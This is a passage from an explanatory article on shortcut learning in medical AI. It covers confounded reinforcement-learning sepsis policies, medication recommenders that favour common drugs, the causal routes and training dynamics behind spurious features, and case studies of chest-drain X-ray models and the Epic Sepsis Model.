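An alternative to copying doctors is to learn from what happened to their patients. Reinforcement learning tries to do this by looking for the sequence of decisions that earns the most reward, which in medicine is usually survival or recovery. The best-known example, the AI Clinician (Komorowski et al., 2018), recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how the system sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 treatments for each. The AI Clinician learned entirely from old records, so it had to estimate the effects of treatments that doctors had chosen for their own reasons.

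In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. The resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died because they were so ill. The algorithm therefore estimated poor outcomes for aggressive treatment. The records included almost no equally ill patients who went untreated, so it had almost no evidence that minimal treatment would be worse, and it recommended the option that doctors had rarely or never tried.

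A second experiment produced the opposite error. When the algorithm could only decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could offer. The overuse disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A headache model that can only output drugs has a similar problem when a patient needs a scan.

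The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original in only 26% of cases. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

The AI Clinician's creators answered their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They had barred the system from choosing treatments that doctors almost never gave, which should prevent the worst of the errors above. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. Their reply seems fair about rare treatments, but it leaves open whether the system's choices were better than the doctors'. A critique by Jeter and colleagues, summarized in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*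 (2026), found that the system's apparent advantage came partly from how its policy was scored.

Scoring a new policy is difficult because nobody has tried it on patients. A common method is to take the old cases in which doctors happened to do what the policy recommends and check how those patients fared. But a sepsis patient's record may contain 20 decisions, and very few cases match the policy on every one. Another method is to predict the results with a model built from the same records. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this, their estimate implied no deaths in a group of patients where 21% had died.

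More recent work suggests the problem extends beyond sepsis. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on a patient's disability after three months, scored from −1 for death to 0 for no symptoms. With a typical reward of this kind, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days raised the apparent advantage to 0.0101 and made it look much more certain (p = 0.0002).

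Disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and the severe cases got more intensive treatment. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's disability and risk of early worsening from their condition before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The policy's advantage shrank by three-quarters, from 0.0101 to 0.0025, and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the correction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, which is too little to explain the drop. The study covers a single registry and does not re-analyse the sepsis data.

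Survival alone is also a noisy training signal, because a strong patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite good care. *medR* (2026) calls the result "superstitious learning" and rewards improvements in the patient's physiology instead. This gives the algorithm more to learn from, but it doesn't make treated and untreated patients comparable.

Researchers now tend to be more careful in their claims. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* learns a policy for giving steroids. It warns that its method cannot remove the bias caused by doctors' choice of treatment, and it presents the policy as a source of hypotheses. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* describes a more direct approach, which is to estimate the effect of steroids on individual patients from pooled randomized trials. These trials assign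 the drug at random, so doctors' reasons for choosing it cannot distort the comparison.

### Do medication recommenders favour common drugs?

The closest real systems to the headache model are medication recommenders. Researchers usually train them on public intensive care records to predict the full list of drugs a patient received. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a list "closely matching the true set". The "true set" is what the doctors prescribed, so the score measures agreement with doctors rather than patients' health.

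Kang and colleagues compared 14 existing methods and split the drugs into four equal groups by how often they appeared in the training records. For each drug, they took the admissions in which the model or the doctors listed it and calculated the percentage in which both did, so a perfect score is 100. The table shows four of the methods on one of the two data sets.

| Method | Rarest drugs | Most common drugs |
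|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 1.5 | 55.2 |
| Logistic regression | 2.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 33.5 |
| COGNet | 10.2 | 59.5 |

COGNet was the best of the 14 models on rare drugs, but it still scored almost six times higher on common ones. An overall score hides most of this gap because most prescriptions are for common drugs. SafeDrug scores 50 when every prescription counts equally, but only 23 when every drug does.

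These figures alone do not prove that the models fall back on common drugs when they should recommend rare ones. Anything rare is harder to predict, and a model could also miss a rare drug by recommending nothing in its place. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though on a much smaller scale, from a manual review of the 23 cases its system handled worst. In 9 of them, the system had seen the patient's diagnosis fewer than three times before, and it suggested nonspecific drugs and missed the one specific to the disease. This is very close to prescribing a painkiller for every headache. In 8 others, the system was too cautious and excluded a whole class of drugs when a lower dose would have been enough.

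General-purpose language models make a different error on this task. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) reports that most of the models tested listed far too many drugs, and that LLaMA suggested nearly every drug it could choose from.

Kang and colleagues' own method tries to make up for the shortage of rare cases. A language model picks a patient who could plausibly have received a rare drug and rewrites the record as if they had. A second language model practises summarizing patient records, then trains on both the real and invented records and recommends drugs one at a time. The whole system scored about 13 out of 100 on the rarest drugs, 30% higher than COGNet, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra records. The system scored slightly below the best existing method on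 the measure that counts every prescription equally, so a developer who chose by that measure would pick the method that is worse on rare drugs.

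## Why does training produce such shortcuts?

A shortcut needs both a misleading association in the records and a training process that builds a rule on it. In the painkiller example, even the best possible predictor would have used the painkiller column, so we mainly need to explain how such associations get into medical records. But models also learn shortcuts when another feature in the data would have been enough on its own, because of how training works.

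### Treatments that start before the diagnosis

A disease can cause symptoms for months before a doctor identifies it. Someone with an undiagnosed tumour of the pancreas, for example, may take painkillers for back pain long before a scan shows the tumour. The records then list the painkillers first and the cancer second, as if one had led to the other. The causal graph has two branches and no arrow from the painkiller to the cancer:

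- undiagnosed disease → early symptoms → painkiller
- undiagnosed disease → later diagnosis

Epidemiologists use the term protopathic bias when a treatment for the early signs of a disease looks like a cause of the disease. For example, the association between painkillers and cancer misleads researchers studying whether painkillers cause cancer, but it is useful for predicting cancer because a new painkiller prescription can be an early warning. It stops being useful when people start taking painkillers for other reasons.

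Everitt's example has the same structure but takes place over hours instead of months. Users fall ill, take a pill, and only then ask the assistant what is wrong.

### Treatments that go to the sickest

In medicine, an "indication" is a reason to give a treatment. The causal graph for confounding by indication, where a treatment looks harmful because sicker patients get it, has three arrows:

- severity → treatment
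- severity → death
- treatment → death

Suppose a drug halves the risk of death from pneumonia, and doctors give it mostly to severe cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 1,800 | 360 | 20% |
| Severe, untreated | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Mild, untreated | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |

Overall, 14% of treated patients die, compared with 3% of untreated ones. A model trained on data without a severity column will learn that the drug is a strong sign of danger, which is true under the doctors' current prescribing habits. But if the hospital starts giving the drug to all 10,000 patients, the model will predict about 1,415 deaths when the true number is 480.

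As in the headache example, recording severity solves this only if nothing else influences the doctors' choices. Doctors also respond to things that are rarely recorded, such as how a patient looks. The sepsis algorithm that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients also went wrong because severity influenced treatment.

### Who ends up in the data

Developers often keep only patients with plenty of data, because a nearly empty record is hard to learn from. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined how this changes the mix of patients, using the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health in classes. Class 1 patients are healthy, while class 4 patients have an illness that constantly threatens their life. Class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1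 patients and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders, so requiring plenty of data makes sicker patients more likely to be included.

This makes diseases look too common. Selection can also create an association between two things that have nothing to do with each other, if both of them bring people into the data:

- infection → clinic visit → record
- daily painkillers → clinic visit → record

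Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have an infection, 2,000 take prescribed painkillers every day, and the two are unrelated. Then 200 people have an infection and take painkillers. If the clinic sees 80% of the people who have an infection, take painkillers or both, and 10% of everyone else, its records will contain 1,600 painkiller takers, of whom 160 (10%) have an infection, and 1,360 other people, of whom 640 (47%) do. In the town as a whole, the infection rate is 10% both for people who take painkillers and for those who don't. A model trained on the clinic's records would treat painkillers as evidence against an infection, which is the reverse of the error in Everitt's example.

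Small mistakes in choosing patients can matter too. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared a simple automatic selection of pneumonia patients with a group that had already been carefully checked. The two groups were close, but errors on a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially. Narrowing the selection helped, although they warn that a much narrower group might have hard-to-estimate biases of its own.

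### What doctors choose to record

A test result appears in a record because somebody ordered the test, and they usually had a reason:

- illness → doctor's suspicion → test ordered
- illness → test result

Suppose doctors order a certain blood test for 80% of patients with an infection and 5% of patients without one. Having a result then multiplies a patient's odds of infection by 16, before anyone looks at the value. If the hospital later tests everybody on arrival, having a result no longer makes infection more likely, but a model trained on the earlier records will still multiply the odds by 16.

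*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes this problem in its own data, where doctors tested patients more often as their disease got worse and often ordered tests because they suspected something was wrong. The pattern of missing tests may therefore carry information about a patient's condition, so the researchers ran separate analyses to measure how much it contributed to the predictions.

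The choice of equipment can also reveal a doctor's suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), an article for young readers, gives the example of a doctor who suspects that a patient has coronavirus. To protect staff, the doctor may send the patient to a different X-ray machine from the one healthy-looking patients use. A model that recognizes the machine from the image can then guess the diagnosis without using how the lungs look.

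In both cases the model relies on a doctor's earlier suspicion, so it will help least with patients whose illness no doctor has suspected.

### Simple features come first

All four routes can give a model information that its other inputs lack. If the record also contains a feature that is enough to establish the diagnosis by itself, the best predictor does not need the painkiller column, but training may still produce a model that relies on it.

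Most research on these shortcuts uses images, because researchers can control exactly what an image contains. The models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the network's error, called the loss, and changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces it fastest.

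*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a classic 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each training image had two halves, a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half alone always identified the class, but the trained networks used only the digits, and replacing the photographs did not change their answers. Larger networks, combinations of several networks and other standard remedies made no difference.

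Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce simple rules even where more complex ones are available. However, the 2026 paper examines the strongest components of what the networks had learned and finds that the networks do generally pick up information about the photographs. If so, a network can contain information about a feature even when that feature has almost no influence on its answers.

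One explanation is speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature is learned faster early in training if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the reliable feature in the input, and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. If it agrees 90% of the time, the left side is 0.8 × β_s, so early in training the model learns the spurious feature faster if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the reliable one.

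A feature learned early may not keep its advantage, but a related theory called gradient starvation offers a reason why it might. Gradient descent changes the weights in response to the remaining error, so once one feature has removed most of the error, little is left to drive learning of another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the original analysis proved that a strong feature weakens the network's final response to a second feature, but did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

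The bias also depends on developers' choices. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the experiment with digits and photographs, but changed the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. This change alone made the network rely less on one half of the image and more on the other, though some shortcut learning remained.

The method used to adjust a model's weights also affects whether it learns shortcuts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at a more even pace. Both methods were tested on images of digits with a misleading pixel added. Ordinary gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A preference for the dominant feature can therefore help a model avoid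 a shortcut, unless the shortcut is itself the dominant feature.

### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) replaced the vague word "simple" with two quantities that they could vary separately. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

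The synthetic data had two hidden features. The reliable one indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so less often. Each example mixed both features into a list of 100 input numbers, with the shortcut's signal multiplied to make it easier to detect. Each network trained on 3,200 examples.

The two features were correlated, so even the statistically best classifier could make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1. One network scored 0.53. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. The bias grew as the researchers added layers.

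Networks with purely linear units, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little bias. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a network with one layer of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's availability and μ is its average distance from the boundary between the two classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, which could be tiny at that point. It also assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class,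 and it approximates the behaviour of the units.

In photographs of birds, networks could pick up the background more easily than the bird. They relied on it more than its predictive value justified, and they identified birds better when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

This study did not include medical records, but the distinction carries over to them. "Takes painkillers: yes" is a single column that a network can use directly. A gradual change across two years of blood tests may be much better evidence, but the network has to combine dozens of values to find it.

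### Why gradient descent can prefer a shortcut to a perfect feature

In Hermann and colleagues' data, both features were sometimes wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a case where the reliable feature was always right, so a model could predict correctly without the shortcut.

Each of their simulated cases had a label of +1 or −1 and 300 input numbers. One number was the label itself. Another was the shortcut, which matched the label in 90% of training cases and was multiplied by 10. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 cases and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

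The model got every training case right but fewer than 40% of the test cases, which is worse than guessing. It was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it didn't.

The explanation lies in the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for this kind of task, is

log(1 + e^(−margin))

where the margin is the model's score for the correct answer, positive if the model is right and larger if it is more confident. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. Earlier mathematical work had established where this leads if a linear rule can get every training case right. The model approaches the "max-margin" rule, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a margin of at least 1.

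This rule favors the shortcut because the shortcut needs little weight. Its values are ten times as large as the perfect feature's, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut fails on about 100 of the 1,000 training cases, but the model can get those right by memorizing their noise. New cases have different noise, so this memorization doesn't help with them.

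Puli and colleagues prove that, with enough training cases, the max-margin rule will almost certainly depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature, under three conditions:

- The shortcut is wrong in fewer than a tenth of the training cases.
- There are enough noise inputs, compared with the number of cases the shortcut gets wrong.
- The shortcut's values are large enough.

The proof does not assume that a model has more weights than training cases, the condition many researchers had blamed for shortcuts. The model in the simulation had only 300 weights for its 1,000 cases.

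If large margins are the cause, a loss that discourages them should help. Puli and colleagues tried several such losses, which push all margins towards the same value. In the simulation, one of them brought test accuracy close to 100%. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is the shortcut, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Large margins therefore explain part of the problem on real images, but many errors remain.

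Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are not the only cause. They analysed linear networks on data that fall into groups, with the shortcut pointing the right way in the large groups and the wrong way in the small ones. With a squared-error loss, which does not reward ever larger margins, the shortcut still dominated. In a simple version of their result, the weight on the feature that marks a group is

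share / (spread + share)

where "share" is the group's share of all cases and "spread" is how much cases vary within groups. With a spread of 1, a group with 45% of the cases gets a weight of 0.31, while one with 5% gets 0.05. With a spread of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the larger group loses most of its advantage.

The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' simulation, the perfect feature has no noise, so one rule can give every case the same margin. Lim and colleagues' cases vary within each group, so no linear rule can do that. Medical data look more like the second situation, since few measurements determine a diagnosis exactly. Lim and colleagues proved their result only for linear networks and artificial data, but they found a similar pattern in a standard image network. The labels that network learned were less accurate than the true labels but easier for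 it to learn.

### What would unlimited data change?

Even unlimited records from the same hospitals would not remove any of the four routes. In the pneumonia example, more patients would only make the estimates of the 14% and 3% death rates more precise, and a model without a severity column would still associate the drug with a higher risk of death.

Puli and colleagues' problem, by contrast, would disappear with unlimited cases. The model could not memorize noise, because any weight on it would eventually cause a mistake. The weights on the perfect feature (w) and the shortcut (v) would then have to satisfy w + 10v ≥ 1 when the shortcut is right and w − 10v ≥ 1 when it is wrong. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and v = 0, so the model would not use the shortcut.

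*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression when the label depends only on the reliable feature and random noise. With enough data, ordinary regression learns no spurious association on average. It does learn one if the developer adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and often improves accuracy on new cases from the same source.

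A penalty on large weights can make a model rely on a shortcut even with unlimited data. Suppose the reliable feature and the shortcut have a correlation of 0.8, and their correct weights are 1 and 0. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.81 and 0.14, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that minimizes test error lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy will therefore accept some reliance on the shortcut. This effect should fade with more data, which normally allow a smaller penalty.

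More data would not remove other parts of the learner's preference. If two features are both always right, like the digits and the photographs, more images of the same kind can't show which one to trust. A model too limited to express the best rule will also keep favouring the most common cases. The shortcut still dominates in Lim and colleagues' analysis, which assumes a very large number of cases.

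More data can even introduce new shortcuts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total for each rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits needed to describe each patient's label because the rule predicts imperfectly. The figures below are invented.

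| Rule | Bits to describe it | Wasted bits per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 |
| Reliable medical rule | 1,100 | 0.1 |
| Rule that also identifies the hospital | 11,100 | 0 |

Training favors the simple shortcut when there are up to 2,500 patients, and the reliable rule from there up to 100,000. Beyond that, it favors using small quirks in a record to identify which hospital it came from, then applying that hospital's habits. This gives the best predictions for the training hospitals, but it may fail at a new one.

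Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with two misleading additions. One was a colour, which was easy to learn, and the other was a set of small watermarks, which a network had to memorize one by one. With little data, networks relied on the colour. With more data, they switched to the digit's shape. In a separate test with watermarks, they later switched from the shape to the watermarks. The amounts of data at which networks switched closely matched the theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts sudden switches. The theory also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, which is rarely true of medical records, where symptoms, treatments and test results overlap.

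## Which real medical systems have failed this way?

The real systems closest to the painkiller example treat evidence of medical care as a sign of disease. Chest X-ray models have relied on the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and hospital sepsis alerts have relied on the tests and drugs that doctors order once they suspect an infection. Other models have made the opposite error, rating patients as low risk because good care had improved their outcomes. Some have relied on signs of the hospital instead of the disease.

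### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In a causal graph, the arrows run from the pneumothorax to the drain and from the drain to the image. Everitt's example has the same structure, with illness leading to a painkiller that appears in the record.

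*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, a neural network that reads chest X-rays. The model had been trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The team then recorded which pneumothoraces in the test images had one.

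They measured the model's performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a pneumothorax than to a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
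| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test images had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. The model was therefore worst at finding the patients who most needed it. (An 80:20 average of the two lower rows would be 0.91, not 0.87, so the three figures probably don't all rest on the same comparison.)

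This comparison shows that the model did better when there was a drain, but not that the drain was the reason. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that images with drains were also more common and had more reliable labels, and either could have helped. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It found that pneumothorax models were consistently more confident when an image contained a drain, even if the patient had no pneumothorax. Those images show no collapse, so better labels or a collapse that is easier to detect can't explain the extra confidence. Patients with drains may still differ in other ways, such as being sicker overall, but the evidence that these models use drains is fairly strong.

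Traces of treatment can be valid evidence of an abnormality. Oakden-Rayner's team also tested a model that sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. It scored 0.98 on images containing metal hardware, compared with 0.91 on abnormal images in general. The labels count hardware as an abnormality, so detecting it is part of the task. Relying on a chest drain, by contrast, is a shortcut because the label is supposed to mean a collapsed lung.

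The labels make the problem worse. The creators of ChestX-ray14 extracted them from radiologists' written reports without verifying them image by image. Some images taken after treatment still have a positive label, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible sign that there was a pneumothorax, so training rewards the model for finding the drain. The labels also distort testing, because a model that correctly classifies a lung as healthy is marked wrong. The 2026 paper therefore repeated its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

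The drain studies used archived images and research models. They report no harm to patients, but Oakden-Rayner's team warn that a regulator could approve such a model based on its overall score.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

The sepsis case matters more because hospitals were using the model. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each hospital patient several times an hour, and a high score alerts staff. The first version was a logistic regression that added up weighted facts from the patient's record, including whether the patient had received antibiotics.

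Antibiotics, like the blood tests described earlier, are a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, often before the patient meets the formal criteria for it. An alert based on them warns doctors of something they already suspect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test of the model. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially lower than its developer had reported. It sent alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases.

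The model caught the other 843 cases. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in 660 of these, so the alert could have sped up treatment in only 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The model therefore added little to ordinary care, but these figures don't show whether a shortcut was the cause, since a model can perform poorly for other reasons.

Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to define it. One Michigan researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called that definition "imprecise", according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

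#### Performance before the doctor acts

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the shortcut more directly. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the same medical center, including 3,766 with sepsis, and recorded when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Blood cultures look for bacteria in the blood, and lactate rises when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

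The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert at that stage was almost no help in predicting whether the patient would develop it.

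The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not prove that the model depended on doctors' orders, because some fall is likely anyway when the record contains less information of every kind, as it does early in a stay. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but no doctors' orders.

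| Model | Before sepsis criteria | Before any of the four orders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The comparison model's performance fell by 0.09 even though it did not use orders. If the same causes lowered the performance of Epic's model by about as much, only the remaining 0.06 of its drop is evidence of the shortcut. Kamran and colleagues also attribute Epic's drop partly to less data and partly to reliance on treatment.

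They used the highest score from the period examined for each stay, which may also have lowered both models' results because a longer period gives more chances for a high score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. This could help explain why an AUC was below 0.5.

Leaving out scores after the first blood culture reduced the AUC to 0.53, while leaving out those after the first order for fluids reduced it only to 0.61. The larger drop for blood cultures fits the shortcut explanation, because a doctor who orders one usually strongly suspects infection. But diagnostic tests also tend to come before treatment, and earlier prediction is harder for any model.

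The shortcut is therefore a reasonable but unproven inference, because Kamran and colleagues compared time periods. A decisive test would be to delete the antibiotics from the same patients' records and recalculate their scores.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said that some of the data behind the model probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". An Epic spokesperson replied that other organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and published findings of positive effects on patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported both statements.

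#### Did the alerts harm anyone?

Neither Michigan study recorded a patient harmed by the alerts. The system could still cause harm, because staff who get many false alarms may start ignoring them, and a low score may reassure a doctor about a patient who is developing sepsis.

The evidence on patient outcomes is limited and mixed. A study that Kamran and colleagues cite found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. But a before-and-after study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts based on the model began.

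*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the second result. The study behind that result used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a campaign against sepsis can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Those patients are more likely to survive, so the death rate would fall even if the alerts did nothing.

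#### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and each hospital system adjusts it using data from its own past patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organizations were still using the original.

The new version appears to depend much less on the timing of doctors' orders. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and compared the model's AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria with its AUC before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

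| Health system | Before sepsis criteria | Before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The largest fall was 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the original model in Kamran's study. False alarms were still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

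The definition of sepsis makes this result harder to interpret. The study used the Sepsis-3 criteria, under which a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Someone with untreated sepsis is therefore labeled as not having it. A model trained on these labels partly predicts what doctors will do, like the earlier model that learned to copy headache prescriptions.

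The alerts could also have influenced the labels, because the hospitals had already turned the model on. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched from the original model. All four systems had already been using the original model's alerts, so this finding is reassuring only about the effect of changing models.

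Dutta and colleagues avoided that loop by hiding the second version's scores from doctors. They studied 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and repeated Kamran's test. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, they found no significant loss of performance when they kept only scores from before doctors recognized sepsis, as marked by the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic.

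One of their own figures seems to contradict this. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That area tends to rise when the disease is more common in the group, so the restriction may have left a higher proportion of patients with sepsis, in which case the two AUCs are not comparable. The lactate result is a reason for further checks, but it doesn't establish that the model used a shortcut.

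The second version still uses medication records, so it could in principle use the same cue as the first. Its alerts may also come too late to help much, even when they precede the formal criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta's study, at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis onset. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many alerts would arrive after an attentive doctor had already started treatment.

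Published AUCs for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Hospitals and definitions of sepsis differ between studies, but Kamran's results show that AUCs for the same model at the same hospital can span that whole range, depending on which scores the researchers include.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

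Care made disease look more likely in the X-ray and sepsis cases, but it can also make a dangerous condition look safe, as it did in a pneumonia project in the 1990s.

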